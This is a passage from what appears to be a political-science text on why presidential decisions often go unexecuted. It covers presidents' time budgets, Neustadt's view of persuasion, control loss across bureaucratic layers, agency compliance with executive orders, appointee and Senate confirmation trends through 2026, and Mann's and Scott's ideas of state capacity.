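| Leading on legislation | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| Ceremonies | 6.7% | 8.8% |
| Communications | 5.1% | 8.3% |
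| Travel | 4.3% | 3.9% |
| Economy and budget | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Party leadership | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Law enforcement | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Length of the logged day | 10 h 2 min | 14 h 31 min |

The two scholars disagree less than they seem to. Sullivan's own figures show that the president's day ranged from 12 hours 3 minutes for George W. Bush to 17 hours 19 minutes for Bill Clinton. New presidents also face much the same demands, so they probably differ least in their first hundred days.

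A president's use of time can change greatly while he is in office, as Nixon's last months show. *Did Nixon quit before he resigned?* tracks his conversations of five minutes or more with eleven senior officials. He averaged more than 65 a week in his first term and fewer than ten in 1974. The collapse began on 6 December 1973, the day Gerald Ford became vice president. His public events did not reveal it, because he kept them up until the end.

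### What the records miss

Public schedules are a poor substitute for presidents' private diaries. Roll Call's *Presidential Office Hours* (2018) measured the time between the first and last appointments on 20,905 days since 1933. Donald Trump's average in his first two years was 6 hours 26 minutes, less than half the figure for Ford, Carter or the first Bush. But Trump's hours came from the schedule his press office issued, while theirs came from private diaries that list short meetings and late calls. Roll Call explained this difference at length. Political Wire's *Trump Worked Less Than Any President Since FDR* (2024), a short item, omits it and gives averages of 6 hours 2 minutes for Trump's whole first term and 6 hours 48 minutes for Joe Biden. A proper comparison isn't possible yet because the archives have not released the diaries of Barack Obama, Trump or Biden.

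The diaries also have gaps. Live Science notes that entries on national security can be vague and lists of participants incomplete. Ford's White House stopped compiling the diary for several months in 1974, and staff later had to reconstruct those months. Reagan's diarist often recorded nothing when he was away from the White House, according to Palgrave's *Where do US Presidents go on Vacation?*, and archivists seem to have filled in those days from Secret Service travel logs.

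Even a complete log does not show what a president was thinking about. Excluding travel and personal life, presidents in Sullivan's data spent a quarter of their time working alone. The log may show that a president was in the office for an hour, but not which memoranda he read or how carefully.

Meetings raise the same difficulty. Donald Regan, Reagan's first Treasury secretary, complained that he had never talked alone with the president about economic policy and that he learned the president's views from the newspapers. Sullivan found 58 occasions in the first hundred days when Regan met the president, many with fewer than five people present. He thinks it highly unlikely that the budget never came up, and he is probably right. But none of the 58 meetings was private, so the diary for that period supports part of Regan's complaint. It cannot show how much Regan told the president.

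Estimates of working hours depend heavily on what counts as work. Sullivan's figure for Clinton comes to about 121 hours a week, including meals, family time and travel. Clinton's White House studied his schedule and counted a 50-hour week, according to The Conversation. Public events took 36 per cent of it, regular meetings 29 per cent, and telephone calls, office work and thinking the remaining 35 per cent. Clinton had wanted four free hours every afternoon to read and talk to people, and sometimes got half that.

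### How the hours trade off

Presidents can lengthen their day for a while, but Sullivan finds that they make up for it with twice as much down time over the next three days. Otherwise, time for one duty has to come from others. When presidents spend more time on Congress or their party, they spend a little less on each of several other duties, including managing the executive branch. More diplomacy or military command usually means less personal time and less time running the White House.

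A crisis can quickly change how a president divides his time. In an earlier analysis reported by Live Science, Sullivan found that the Bay of Pigs crisis more than doubled the time Kennedy gave to military duties. Eisenhower and Nixon, who took office during long wars, made no comparable shift. This seems to fit Jones and Baumgartner's model, in which a sudden shock gets more attention than a continuing problem, but too few crises have occurred in presidents' first hundred days to test this.

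Presidents since Johnson have spent about 130 minutes a day managing White House decisions and 93 minutes managing the executive branch. For Eisenhower and Kennedy, the figures were about 49 and 62 minutes. The White House staff grew over the same period, but in Sullivan's statistical models, which allow for other influences, a larger staff generally reduces the president's management work and leaves more time for duties such as diplomacy. Presidents spend more time settling disputes among senior aides when several of them have equal access.

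### A president's time budget

A president who worked 3,000 hours a year, or about 58 a week, and spent a fifth of them running the executive branch would have 600 hours for that work. Divided equally, those hours would allow 90 minutes a year for each of 400 agencies, or 18 minutes for each of 2,000 programmes.

Clinton's 50-hour week comes to 2,600 hours a year, a reasonable total for someone in charge of a large organisation. A study that recorded the time of 27 chief executives in 15-minute units found that they worked an average of 62.5 hours a week (Fortune, 2018), which is about 3,250 a year.

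A fifth is too high, however. Sullivan measured the share as 10.7 per cent of the whole logged day, or 13.3 per cent excluding personal time and travel. Applying the second figure to 3,000 working hours cuts the time per agency to an hour. But the logged days are long, and presidents who kept up that pace all year would spend 567 hours managing the executive branch, almost as many as in the original example.

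| Basis | Hours a year | Per agency (400) | Per programme (2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 hours, assumed share of 20% | 600 | 90 min | 18 min |
| 3,000 hours, measured share of 13.3% | 398 | 60 min | 12 min |
| Logged day of 14 h 31 min, measured share of 10.7% | 567 | 85 min | 17 min |

All three figures may be too low, because departments also do the work that Sullivan counts as diplomacy, military command, economic policy and law enforcement. Including those duties raises the last figure to about five hours per agency. But the calculation also assumes that presidents lose no time switching between subjects and need none to learn what an agency does before making decisions about it.

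No president divides the time equally among programmes. An hour a week on one favoured programme adds up to 52 hours a year, as much time as more than 180 programmes would get at 17 minutes each.

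## Why presidential orders are not carried out automatically

Even a programme that gets an hour of the president's time every week depends on other people to carry out the president's decisions. Harry Truman made this point when he predicted what would happen to Dwight Eisenhower, who was used to the Army: "He'll sit here, and he'll say 'Do this! Do that!' And nothing will happen."

*With the Stroke of a Pen* (Mayer 2001) takes the remark from Richard Neustadt's *Presidential Power* (1960). Neustadt had been an aide to Truman, and he sent the book to his publisher in the next-to-last year of Eisenhower's presidency (Greenstein 2010, *Standing Neustadt on His Head*). By the time he reported the prediction, therefore, he already had an opinion about how it had turned out.

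### Neustadt's three commands

Neustadt examined three orders that people obeyed at once. In April 1951 Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in Korea, who had publicly opposed Truman's war policy. A year later he had the commerce secretary seize 86 steel mills to prevent a strike. In September 1957 Eisenhower sent troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, so that nine black students could attend a high school that a federal court had ordered the city to integrate.

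Neustadt called presidential orders that are carried out automatically "self-executing" and thought they had five things in common. The president was unmistakably and personally involved, the wording was clear, and the order was public. The people who received it controlled everything they needed to carry it out, and they did not doubt the president's authority to give it.

The conditions under which a presidential order is carried out automatically rarely occur together. In 2009 Barack Obama publicly ordered the closure of the detention camp at Guantánamo Bay, as he had promised in his campaign. The officials responsible did not control the necessary money, and Congress refused to provide it (Nou 2025, *Presidential Brokering in the Regulatory State*).

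Neustadt saw even the three successful commands as signs of weakness. According to Dilettante Scholar's summary of the chapter in *Richard Neustadt Presidential Power* (2010), the presidents used them only after gentler methods had failed, and did not achieve their larger aims. The Korean War went on for two more years. The steel companies obeyed under protest and sued, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, and the steelworkers then struck for seven weeks. In Little Rock, the governor closed the city's high schools for the entire 1958–59 school year.

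Neustadt concluded that "presidential power is the power to persuade". Department heads, legislators and generals have their own duties and supporters, so a president usually has to convince them that what he wants is also good for them. According to the reading notes in adambrown.info's *Neustadt Presidential Power*, persuasion is easier if they expect him to punish opposition and if he is popular with voters, since low popularity encourages resistance.

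Persuasion works in more situations than command, but it takes more time. A president can sign an order in a minute, while winning over a reluctant cabinet member may take several meetings. If Neustadt was right that presidential power is mainly the power to persuade, limited attention restricts a president's power over subordinates as well as the number of subjects he can study.

### How an intention weakens on the way down

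Even after a president persuades the head of an agency, the agency head still has to pass the decision on. The economist Gordon Tullock described in 1965 how superiors lose control as instructions move down a hierarchy. Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) models this loss of control mathematically to explain why firms do not grow without limit.

Suppose that each layer preserves a fraction *α* of the intention that reaches it. After *n* layers the share that remains is

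*α*ⁿ,

and the control loss is 1 − *α*ⁿ. If each layer preserves 90 per cent, six layers preserve 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. If each preserves 98 per cent, six layers preserve about 89 per cent.

| Layers | 90% preserved at each | 95% preserved at each | 98% preserved at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| 3 | 73% | 86% | 94% |
| 6 | 53% | 74% | 89% |
| 11 | 31% | 57% | 80% |

The US civilian workforce would need eleven layers with a span of control of four, but only six with a span of twelve. Wide spans therefore look better in this table, but a superior with twelve subordinates has less time to explain things to each, which could lower *α*.

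The percentages are only illustrations, since nobody has measured *α* for a government, and it probably varies from layer to layer. An order to dismiss a general passes through very few layers, while a new safety rule may pass through all of them.

Written orders can reduce the loss, because an official at the bottom who reads the president's own text does not depend on a chain of summaries. This may be one reason why clarity and publicity mattered in Neustadt's cases. Spot checks also help, because officials who cannot tell when someone will inspect their work have a reason to do it properly all the time. However, van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, simulate Williamson's model with communication quality that changes over time, and argue that every hierarchy eventually loses control permanently.

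The model also does not distinguish between two causes of a lower *α*. An official may misunderstand an order, or he may quietly weaken it because he disagrees. Clearer communication, including by AI systems that relay instructions, would help with misunderstanding but might only make disagreement easier to see.

### Replies to Neustadt

Several scholars thought Neustadt had underrated what presidents can do without persuading anyone. *Power without Persuasion* (Howell 2003) emphasised their ability to act alone. When a president moves first, opponents must undo what has been done. Congress can pass a statute against an executive order, but the president can veto it, and an override needs two-thirds of both houses (Harvard Kennedy School explainer).

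Mayer, who also thinks formal power matters, gives an example from 1995. Bill Clinton wanted Congress to approve $40 billion in loan guarantees for Mexico, whose economy was close to collapse. The leaders of both parties in Congress could not get their members to agree. Clinton then authorised $20 billion himself from a fund that Congress had created in 1934 to protect the dollar, and Congress could not stop him.

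Clinton's decision is good evidence that presidents can act without Congress, but it is less useful for judging their control over subordinates. The Treasury ran the fund and could make the guarantees itself, so the decision met Neustadt's conditions. A president who wants a new regulation from an unwilling agency is in a weaker position.

Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, was deputy director of Clinton's Domestic Policy Council before she wrote *Presidential Administration* (2001). She regarded formal directives as Clinton's most important means of controlling agencies. As Nou summarises her argument, a directive in legal language draws on the president's authority to command and can commit an agency to a policy it was resisting. It also draws public attention to the agency, which makes inaction more embarrassing.

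In *The Politicized Presidency* (1985), the political scientist Terry Moe explains why presidents keep trying to get round the agencies. They centralise by moving decisions into the White House, and they politicise by choosing appointees for their loyalty. In a passage that Nou quotes, Moe writes that a president can count on "unequaled responsiveness from his own people", so he sees a bigger and better organised White House as directly serving his interests. Both strategies make sense for a president who cannot persuade every official one at a time. But centralising gives the White House more work, and the agency usually still has to issue the rule because Congress gave it the power to do so.

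### Who writes the orders

Presidents often rely on departments and agencies to draft executive orders. Rudalevige (2021), in *By Executive Order*, traced the origins of more than 500 orders issued since the 1930s and more than 200 that presidents considered but never issued. According to passages quoted on the legal blog Notice & Comment, departments and agencies did most of the drafting for about six orders in ten, and nearly all of it for 44 to 49 per cent.

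Orders that began in the White House also went to the agencies for review and negotiation, and some that presidents cared about were never issued.

An agency may want an order because the president's signature settles a dispute with another department or gives a plan more authority. When the agency then carries out the order, the president has only approved what it already wanted to do. Even a perfect record of compliance would therefore not prove that presidents control agencies. Presidents still have some influence, because agencies have reason to propose things the president is likely to sign.

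### Whether agencies comply

Kennedy (2014), in *Executive orders are not always effective*, looked for signs that agencies had acted on orders from 1989 to 2011. He counted a response when an agency published a final rule that cited the order as part of its authority. The probability of such a response to any given order was slightly under 2.5 per cent.

Many orders do not call for a rule, so that figure is much less alarming than it sounds. An order that creates a temporary advisory committee, for example, needs none. The probability of a rule rose to about 8.5 per cent when an order named the agency, about 35 per cent when it asked for a rule without naming an agency, and about 67 per cent when it did both.

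Kennedy's most useful figure covers orders that told a particular agency to do something he could observe. He found no response to about a third of them. His method cannot show why those orders got no response, or whether the rules that agencies did publish did what the president wanted.

Departments with many separate parts responded to orders no less often than others, although Kennedy had expected orders to get lost in them. This is some evidence against the simplest account of control loss, but a department with many parts does not necessarily have more layers. An agency's general political leaning also made no noticeable difference, but agencies whose heads disagreed with the president responded less.

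Agencies with a larger share of political appointees also responded less. Kennedy suggests that presidents may have gained loyalty but lost competence. He did not measure competence, however, and calls the explanation speculative. If he is right, Moe's two strategies can interfere with each other, because a White House that makes more decisions needs capable agencies to carry them out.

Kennedy and Rudalevige (2025), in *Implementing executive orders in the administrative state*, studied 103 orders from 1988 to 2004. Agencies that Congress had insulated from presidential control responded less to orders that the White House had written without their involvement. Agencies responded more to specific instructions, and more when they had the expertise and resources to comply. Whether the White House or the agency had drafted the order made little difference by itself.

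When a directive produces no result, the president has to work out whom to blame. *Presidential directives in a resistant bureaucracy* (Acs 2020) presents a formal model in which the president can remove appointees but not career officials, and cannot observe how much each group contributed to a directive's success. The threat of removal can make appointees work harder. But career officials may be responsible for the failure, so dismissing the appointee may not help.

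In the model, this uncertainty affects what presidents order, including how ambitious a directive is and which agencies it covers. Acs applies the model to two instructions in Clinton's 1993 order on regulatory planning, which went to different sets of agencies and met with uneven compliance. If presidents avoid giving orders that agencies would ignore, compliance would look better than it is, because those orders never enter the data.

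### Orders for an audience

Some presidents may not mind much if an order has little effect. Kenneth Lowande argues in *False Front* (2024) that presidents often issue orders to get credit for acting. In an interview about the book, Grossmann's *Will Trump have unilateral power or just pretend he does?* (2024), Lowande contrasts two kinds of order from Donald Trump's first term.

The order that created the 1776 Commission, on the teaching of American history, was long, cited no statute and produced a short report. The orders that imposed tariffs on China were brief, named the law that authorised them and stated exactly what would change. Lowande estimates that about one in four domestic orders resembles the 1776 Commission order.

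He judged the orders by their wording, so the estimate concerns what they could have done rather than what they did. He said he did not know how many executive actions agencies carry out. Even a substantive order can be delayed. Trump ordered a border wall in his first month as president in 2017, but construction did not start for another two years, largely for lack of money.

Full obedience to an order can make things worse. After the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, Obama told all federal police to ask the firearms bureau to trace every gun they recovered. Previously, the investigating officer had decided whether a trace was worthwhile. One office in West Virginia does all the tracing, from paper and microfilm, because the law forbids a searchable database of gun owners. The usual wait, which had been five to seven days, grew to more than two weeks. The instruction had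 reached the officers intact, but the White House had not provided for the extra work.

### Counting executive orders

The Federal Register, the government's official journal, has published executive orders since 1936. The counts below cover complete presidencies, except for the last count, which comes from Angry Bear's *Who Signed the Most?* (2026) and runs to 26 March 2026.

| President | Executive orders | Average per year |
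|---|---|---|
| Jimmy Carter | 320 | 80 |
| Ronald Reagan | 381 | 48 |
| George H. W. Bush | 166 | 42 |
| Bill Clinton | 364 | 46 |
| George W. Bush | 291 | 36 |
| Barack Obama | 276 | 35 |
| Donald Trump, first term | 220 | 55 |
| Joe Biden | 162 | 41 |
| Donald Trump, second term to 26 March 2026 | 252 | 214 |

Counts of executive orders differ a little between sources. Crews (2026), in *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026*, gives George W. Bush 302 and Obama 291. His totals probably differ from others because he counts by calendar year, which credits new presidents with their predecessors' last orders. He gives Franklin Roosevelt 3,467, far more than any president since.

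Trump signed 26 executive orders on the first day of his second term and one on the first day of his first, according to USAFacts' *How many executive orders has each president signed?*. He signed 225 in 2025 and 27 in the first twelve weeks of 2026, about half the 2025 pace.

These numbers cover only one kind of document. Jon Rogowski, a political scientist interviewed in Grossmann's *Do presidents have the power to act alone?* (2023), and his colleague Aaron Kaufman collected about 34,000 presidential directives of all kinds from 1946 to 2020, roughly 450 a year, and estimate that about a fifth were significant. Over that period, presidents came to issue fewer executive orders and proclamations but more memoranda, which can give officials much the same instructions with less publicity. Presidents were more likely to choose these less publicized forms when the other party controlled Congress.

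Some important decisions do not carry the president's signature. Lowande cites the 2012 programme that protected from deportation many people who had been brought to the country illegally as children. His corrected count leaves out routine signed orders, such as those on federal pay, and adds unsigned actions that the White House directed. It shows occasional spikes but no steady rise. Rogowski found that recent presidents had issued directives at the highest rate in American history. The two findings differ at least partly because Lowande and Rogowski counted different things.

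Some presidential orders never take full effect. Opponents went to court to challenge almost 30 per cent of the orders from the first hundred days of Trump's second term, according to the Harvard Kennedy School explainer. A large number of orders may also partly reflect how many of a predecessor's policies a president wants to cancel.

Issuing more orders also creates more follow-up work. Lowande told Grossmann shortly after the 2024 election that the president would remain a "decision-making bottleneck". He expected Trump's second term to bring large changes at the departments of Justice and Homeland Security but little change in other parts of the government. In *Civic courage in an age of executive action*, he writes that an administration that had to enforce all its orders would soon run out of capacity, so it hopes people will comply without being forced.

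### Brokering

For the few rules they care about most, presidents since Richard Nixon have increasingly used a slower method, which law professor Jennifer Nou calls presidential brokering. The White House office that reviews draft regulations, which Nou once advised, usually sees a rule only after the agency has made the main choices. Brokering starts earlier. Staff of a White House policy council bring the agency together with other offices, collect options, test the arguments and send up only the disputes they cannot settle. In the formal version, disputes go from a working committee to deputy secretaries, then to cabinet members, and finally to the president.

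Nou's main example is a rule on disability benefits for children. The welfare law that Clinton signed in August 1996 required a stricter standard without defining exactly how strict, and gave the Social Security Administration ninety days to act. Clinton put his Domestic Policy Council in charge. Its director, Carol Rasco, placed the rule second on a list of ten urgent matters, set up biweekly meetings on welfare reform and told cabinet members that the new law was one of the president's highest priorities. Between meetings, her staff pressed the agency's appointees for progress.

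This was the kind of persuasion Neustadt described, but aides did most of it. They also decided who attended, how to present the options and which disagreements the president would hear about. Nou thinks Bernstein and Rodríguez gave too little weight to this influence because they relied on the agencies' point of view. Her evidence comes largely from White House documents, which may exaggerate the aides' influence.

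Brokering takes so much staff time that it can cover only a small share of the thousands of rules agencies issue each year. Skipping it may make policies harder to defend in court. Nou points out that Trump's first administration often skipped it, and that its agencies lost 192 of 246 court challenges to their policies. She suggests that poor preparation was part of the reason, although an administration that tests the limits of the law would probably lose many cases anyway.

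## Political appointees and Senate confirmation

White House aides can broker only a few rules at a time, so a president relies on his appointees in the agencies for most of the government's work. A president who spends two hours choosing an assistant secretary may avoid hundreds of decisions over the next two years. The appointee notices problems, settles them roughly as the president would, and learns what the career staff are doing. This works only if the appointee shares the president's aims and knows the agency well enough to carry them out. Besides saving the president time, appointees make subordinates less likely to refuse orders.

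### Kinds of appointment

An American president can make more than 4,000 appointments, while most countries have between a few dozen and a few hundred political appointees, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Politicization of Federal Leadership*. The Partnership is a nonpartisan organisation that campaigns for fewer appointees. Even 4,000 appointees amount to only about one for every 675 civilian employees.

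| Type | Number | Senate vote | Typical posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate-confirmed | More than 1,300 posts | Yes | Department heads, assistant secretaries, general counsels, ambassadors |
| Non-career senior executives | 770 people (January 2026) | No | Senior managers in agencies |
| Schedule C | 1,835 people (January 2026) | No | Chiefs of staff, policy advisers, confidential assistants |
| Other presidential appointments | Most of the rest | No | Members of boards and commissions, some White House posts |

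The non-career executives belong to the Senior Executive Service (SES), a corps of top managers who are mostly career officials. Schedule C is a legal category for confidential or policy-making jobs.

The number of Senate-confirmed posts in executive agencies has grown by nearly 60 per cent since 1960, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Political Appointee Tracker*, though the Partnership elsewhere puts the growth at more than 70 per cent. Departments now have several layers of confirmed appointees. A president's intention can weaken at each layer, so adding appointees does not always give the president closer control.

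### From selection to the Senate floor

The White House Presidential Personnel Office looks for candidates and checks their records and loyalties. For Senate-confirmed posts, the FBI also investigates their backgrounds and ethics officials review their finances. The president then submits a nomination to the Senate, where a committee questions the nominee and votes on whether to send the nomination to the full Senate. Confirmation requires a simple majority vote.

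If no senator objects, the chamber can approve a nominee in moments by voice vote or unanimous consent. If even one objects, the leadership must hold a vote on ending debate, wait a set number of hours and then hold a final vote.

Skipping early checks on an appointee saves time at first but can lead to wasted time later. In October 2026 Donald Trump chose Katie Zacharia as press secretary without detailed background checks, and she resigned after five days amid questions about her legal credentials, according to Washington Post reporting summarised in Raw Story's *Trump admin 'running out of time' to fill posts* (2026). The job doesn't require Senate confirmation, so no Senate committee had examined her record.

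Confirmation has become much slower since the 1980s. The whole-term averages below come from the Partnership for Public Service's *Ready, Set...Wait* (2025), and the figures for shorter periods come from analyses by Chris Piper of the Partnership. Delays usually lengthen as a term goes on, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Average days to confirm | First 300 days | First 400 days | Whole term |
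|---|---|---|---|
| Ronald Reagan, first term | 26 | – | 49 |
| Donald Trump, first term | 68 | 78 | 161 |
| Joe Biden | – | – | 193 |
| Donald Trump, second term | 145 | 157 | – |

Biden's nominees spent an average of 121 days in committee and 70 on the Senate floor, according to Federal News Network's *Amid growing delays, Partnership calls for reforms to Senate confirmation process* (2024). Voting on each nominee the day the committee finished would have cut the total by only a little over a third.

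The floor stage slowed because senators stopped approving routine nominees by voice vote or unanimous consent. The Senate approved 98 per cent of Bill Clinton's first-term civilian nominees in one of these two ways, 90 per cent of Barack Obama's and 57 per cent of Biden's. For Trump's second term the share was 1 per cent by July 2026. These figures come from the Senate Majority Leader's *Senate Republicans Begin to Process Fifth En Bloc Batch of Trump Nominations* (2026), a partisan document that draws on the public record.

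### Voting on nominees in groups

In September 2025, after Democrats had forced separate votes on almost every nominee for months, the Republican majority changed the Senate's rules so that one vote could confirm many at once. The change adapted an idea that the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the independent Angus King had proposed two years earlier, according to the Senate Majority Leader's *Senate Republicans Move a Fourth Batch of Nominations* (2026). Cabinet secretaries and judges with life tenure still need individual votes.

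The first five groups contained 48, 107, 97, 49 and 74 nominees. These 375 people made up about 63 per cent of the civilian nominees confirmed in Trump's second term by August 2026.

The change greatly reduced the Senate's work on the floor. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *Fewer nominees, easier confirmations*, the Senate took 253 recorded votes on Trump's executive nominees before the change, and only 36 between the change and the 400th day of his term, in February 2026. The rate fell from about one vote a day to one every four or five days. By day 400, the Senate had confirmed a larger share of Trump's nominees than of any president's since George W. Bush.

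Yet the average delay rose from 145 days to 157 between the 300th and 400th days, partly because the new rule did not speed up committees. Group votes may also have raised the average by adding nominees who had already waited a long time. Suppose the Senate confirms ten nominees after 60 days each, then confirms ten more in a group vote after 200 days each. The average rises from 60 days to 130, even though the vote ended the second group's wait. The longer average is therefore poor evidence that the rule failed.

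Trump also began sending the Senate fewer names. He made a record number of nominations in his first hundred days but only 43 between days 201 and 300, about a third of the usual number, as Piper (2025) reports in *Momentum lost*. He made 25 in the next hundred days. The Senate's rule change cannot have caused this decline, because nominations had already slowed in April 2025, five months earlier. By April 2026 Republican leaders were reporting that almost no backlog remained, partly because there were so few new nominees.

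By November 2026, the shortage of nominees had become the main obstacle to filling leadership posts in the fifteen cabinet departments. Nearly 100 of about 300 posts were vacant, and only 29 of the vacant posts had a nominee, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Time Is Running Out for Trump's Unconfirmed Nominees* (2026), so faster Senate voting could have filled at most 29 of them.

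The group procedure also depends on agreement within the majority party, since one Republican senator can keep a nominee out of a package. Republican senators left three ambassadorial nominees out of the package they assembled in December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Republicans Brawl Over Trump's Diplomatic Nominees* (2026). The package cleared a procedural vote 51 to 36 on 3 December, as recorded in Yeas & Nays' *An executive resolution authorizing the en bloc consideration in Executive Session* (2026). Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027 and will then decide which nominees reach the floor.

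### Why the White House ran short of nominees

Some of the shortage came from the White House's selection process. The administration had withdrawn 53 nominations by 27 October 2025, a record in figures that go back to George W. Bush, according to Brookings' *300 days into the Trump administration* (2025). *Nominees on the run* (Piper, 2025) describes a personnel office that put speed ahead of thorough vetting, and finds that Trump dropped nominees for insufficient loyalty more often than his predecessors did. The White House withdrew one nominee for the Department of Veterans Affairs after learning of a donation to Mitch McConnell, a Republican senator who had fallen out with Trump.

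A stricter loyalty test leaves fewer candidates, takes longer to apply, and makes recommending anyone risky. One Trump veteran quoted by Raw Story compared the job to playing basketball for a coach who benches anyone who misses a shot, and said the incentive was "to never do anything". On this account, the president's aides had enough time to find candidates but were afraid to recommend them.

Appointees have also been leaving quickly. *Trump appointees confirmed by the Senate are exiting their jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) reports record departures among confirmed officials, and *Trump is staffing up agencies with political appointees* (Newhouse, 2026) reports high turnover among appointees who need no confirmation. Even in ordinary times, confirmed appointees serve only about 18 months to two years on average. If the Senate then takes 157 days to confirm each successor, the post has no confirmed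 holder for about a fifth of the time, even if the president nominates someone on the day the last one leaves.

### Acting officials

Someone usually does the work of a vacant post. Federal law lets certain officials serve in an acting capacity, normally for no more than 210 days, though a pending nomination can extend the period. Trump has said he likes acting officials because they let him "make moves". Piper thinks long confirmation delays encourage this preference, since a president can install an acting official at once instead of waiting five months for a confirmed one.

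Acting officials can be useful to a president, as they were at Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that arrests and deports people in the country illegally. Trump did not nominate a director and instead made Caleb Vitello acting head. Within a month the administration reassigned Vitello for not making arrests aggressively enough, and Todd Lyons replaced him. The White House could not have made the change so quickly if it had needed to find a new nominee and wait for the Senate.

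Acting officials are less useful for work that takes years, because neither they nor other officials know how long they will stay. Some also have another full-time job. In early 2026 Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, also became acting head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The two agencies have different missions and headquarters in different states. The president had one fewer person to choose, but each agency had less of its leader's attention.

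A president can leave posts vacant without having lost control or interest. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes the immigration agency, was central to Trump's programme, yet it received only ten nominations in his first 300 days, half as many as under Obama. The Department of Education, which Trump wanted to dismantle, also received fewer than usual. Acting officials were probably enough at Homeland Security because the White House was watching closely, and at Education because Trump did not want to build much there.

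### Appointees who need no confirmation

While nominations fell, the administration filled other political posts at record speed. One year into his second term, Trump had 2,571 Schedule C and non-career SES appointees in place. He had 1,533 at the same point in his first term, and Biden had 1,793. The 1,835 Schedule C appointees at the end of January 2026 were the most in at least forty years, above the previous record of 1,783 under George H. W. Bush.

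Appointees who do not need Senate confirmation can watch an agency, carry messages from the White House and press officials for results. But many of the powers Congress gives to agencies belong to officials in Senate-confirmed posts. A Schedule C adviser can urge an assistant secretary to sign a decision but generally cannot sign it in the assistant secretary's place.

Over the same year the number of career senior executives fell by 28 per cent, from 8,127 to 5,837, through resignations, retirements and dismissals. Trump's 770 political appointees therefore made up 11.7 per cent of the SES members in post. If no career executives had left, they would have made up less than 9 per cent. The law limits political appointees to 10 per cent of all SES positions allocated to agencies, including empty ones. With 8,845 positions allocated, a president may appoint 884 people, so the 770 were within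 the limit.

Two new categories, neither included in the Partnership's totals, could extend political control further. The 2026 regulation moved tens of thousands of career posts into Schedule Policy/Career. The officials in those posts do not become political appointees, but the administration can dismiss them much more easily. Schedule G creates a new class of political appointee and, like Schedule C, has no legal limit on numbers.

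### Appointees and agency performance

In *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007), the political scientist David Lewis compared federal programmes in bureaus run by political appointees with those in bureaus run by career officials, using the scores that George W. Bush's budget office gave programmes for planning, management and results. Programmes under appointees scored lower. Career chiefs had usually spent longer in the bureau and stayed longer in the post, and both were associated with higher scores. Appointees tended to have more education and more varied careers, but neither was associated with higher scores.

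Gallo and Lewis returned to these scores in *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance* (2012) and found that appointees from the president's campaign or party did worse than other appointees. This suggests that performance depends on how appointees are chosen as well as on their political status.

However, presidents do not assign appointees at random. They may put them in charge of programmes that are already troubled or controversial, which would score lower whoever ran them. But the scores came from the president's own budget office, which had little reason to mark his appointees down. Programmes probably do perform worse under appointees, though how much worse is less certain.

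Agencies also seem to perform worse when appointed leadership posts are empty, according to two studies the Partnership cites (Piper and Lewis 2023; Richardson, Piper and Lewis 2025). Career officials often fill these posts temporarily, but they may lack the authority and political backing of a permanent career chief, which could reconcile this result with the earlier finding. Cause and effect are hard to separate here too, because good candidates may avoid a badly run agency.

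A programme's score is also a poor measure of whether a president got what he wanted. An appointee sent to shrink an agency may lower its performance on purpose, which would count as failure on Lewis's measure but which the president would see as evidence of his control over the agency. Kennedy came closer to measuring whether presidents get what they want, and found that agencies with more appointees responded less to executive orders.

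Loyal appointees probably extend a president's reach most when the task is to stop something, such as a grant, a contract or an investigation. That takes little more than a willing official with the authority to sign. Creating a new benefit or writing a regulation that will survive in court takes people who know the law, the data and the agency's past mistakes. In January 2026 the government had 2,290 fewer career executives to supply that knowledge than a year earlier.

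## State capacity and the reach of government

A president cannot replace that knowledge by giving clearer orders or choosing more loyal appointees. It is part of what political scientists call state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions. Many rulers with almost unlimited freedom to decide have had very little state capacity.

### Despotic and infrastructural power

The sociologist Michael Mann distinguished two kinds of state power in *The autonomous power of the state* (Mann 1984). Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without regularly negotiating with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory.

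The emperor of China had great despotic power. As the Son of Heaven he "owned" the whole country and could do as he wished with anyone in it, but he had few means of reaching most of his subjects. Mann compares such rulers to a Red Queen who can have the head of anyone at hand cut off but is little danger to people out of her sight.

Modern democracies have the opposite combination. Their leaders cannot openly kill opponents or seize their property, but their tax offices can assess incomes and collect tax at source, which Mann says no state could do before about 1850. He sorts states into four types.

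| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal (medieval Europe) | Bureaucratic (modern capitalist democracies) |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial (ancient Egypt, Rome) | Authoritarian (Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union) |

Real states only approximate these ideal types. Mann thinks Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably gave up some infrastructural power in exchange for despotic power, since neither mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did.

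Infrastructural power has mostly grown over history, while despotic power has risen and fallen. Mann attributes the growth to techniques such as writing, coinage, standard weights and measures, faster transport and a division of labour among officials. But merchants, churches and rebels can use most of these techniques too, so a new technique does not necessarily strengthen the state against society. It also does not necessarily give the leader more time to direct what the state does.

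### Legibility

A state cannot tax a field or conscript a man if it has no record of them. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott called a society legible when officials can understand it from standard records. Villagers know who farms each strip of land, who may graze animals there after the harvest, and which of several men called John owes money. An official from the capital knows none of this, and each village has its own arrangements.

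States imposed permanent surnames, uniform measures and maps that assigned each plot to an owner. In 1849 the Spanish governor of the Philippines ordered people to take surnames from a catalogue, partly to make them easier to tax. Once a register lists the owner, area and quality of every plot, a clerk can work out each owner's tax without visiting the village, and a minister can compare provinces on a single page.

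Legibility thus saves a leader's attention by leaving things out. The register, for example, has no column for grazing rights. Scott argued that several grand schemes, including Soviet collective farms and the forced resettlement of villagers in Tanzania, failed partly because planners ignored local knowledge missing from their records.

### Measuring state capacity

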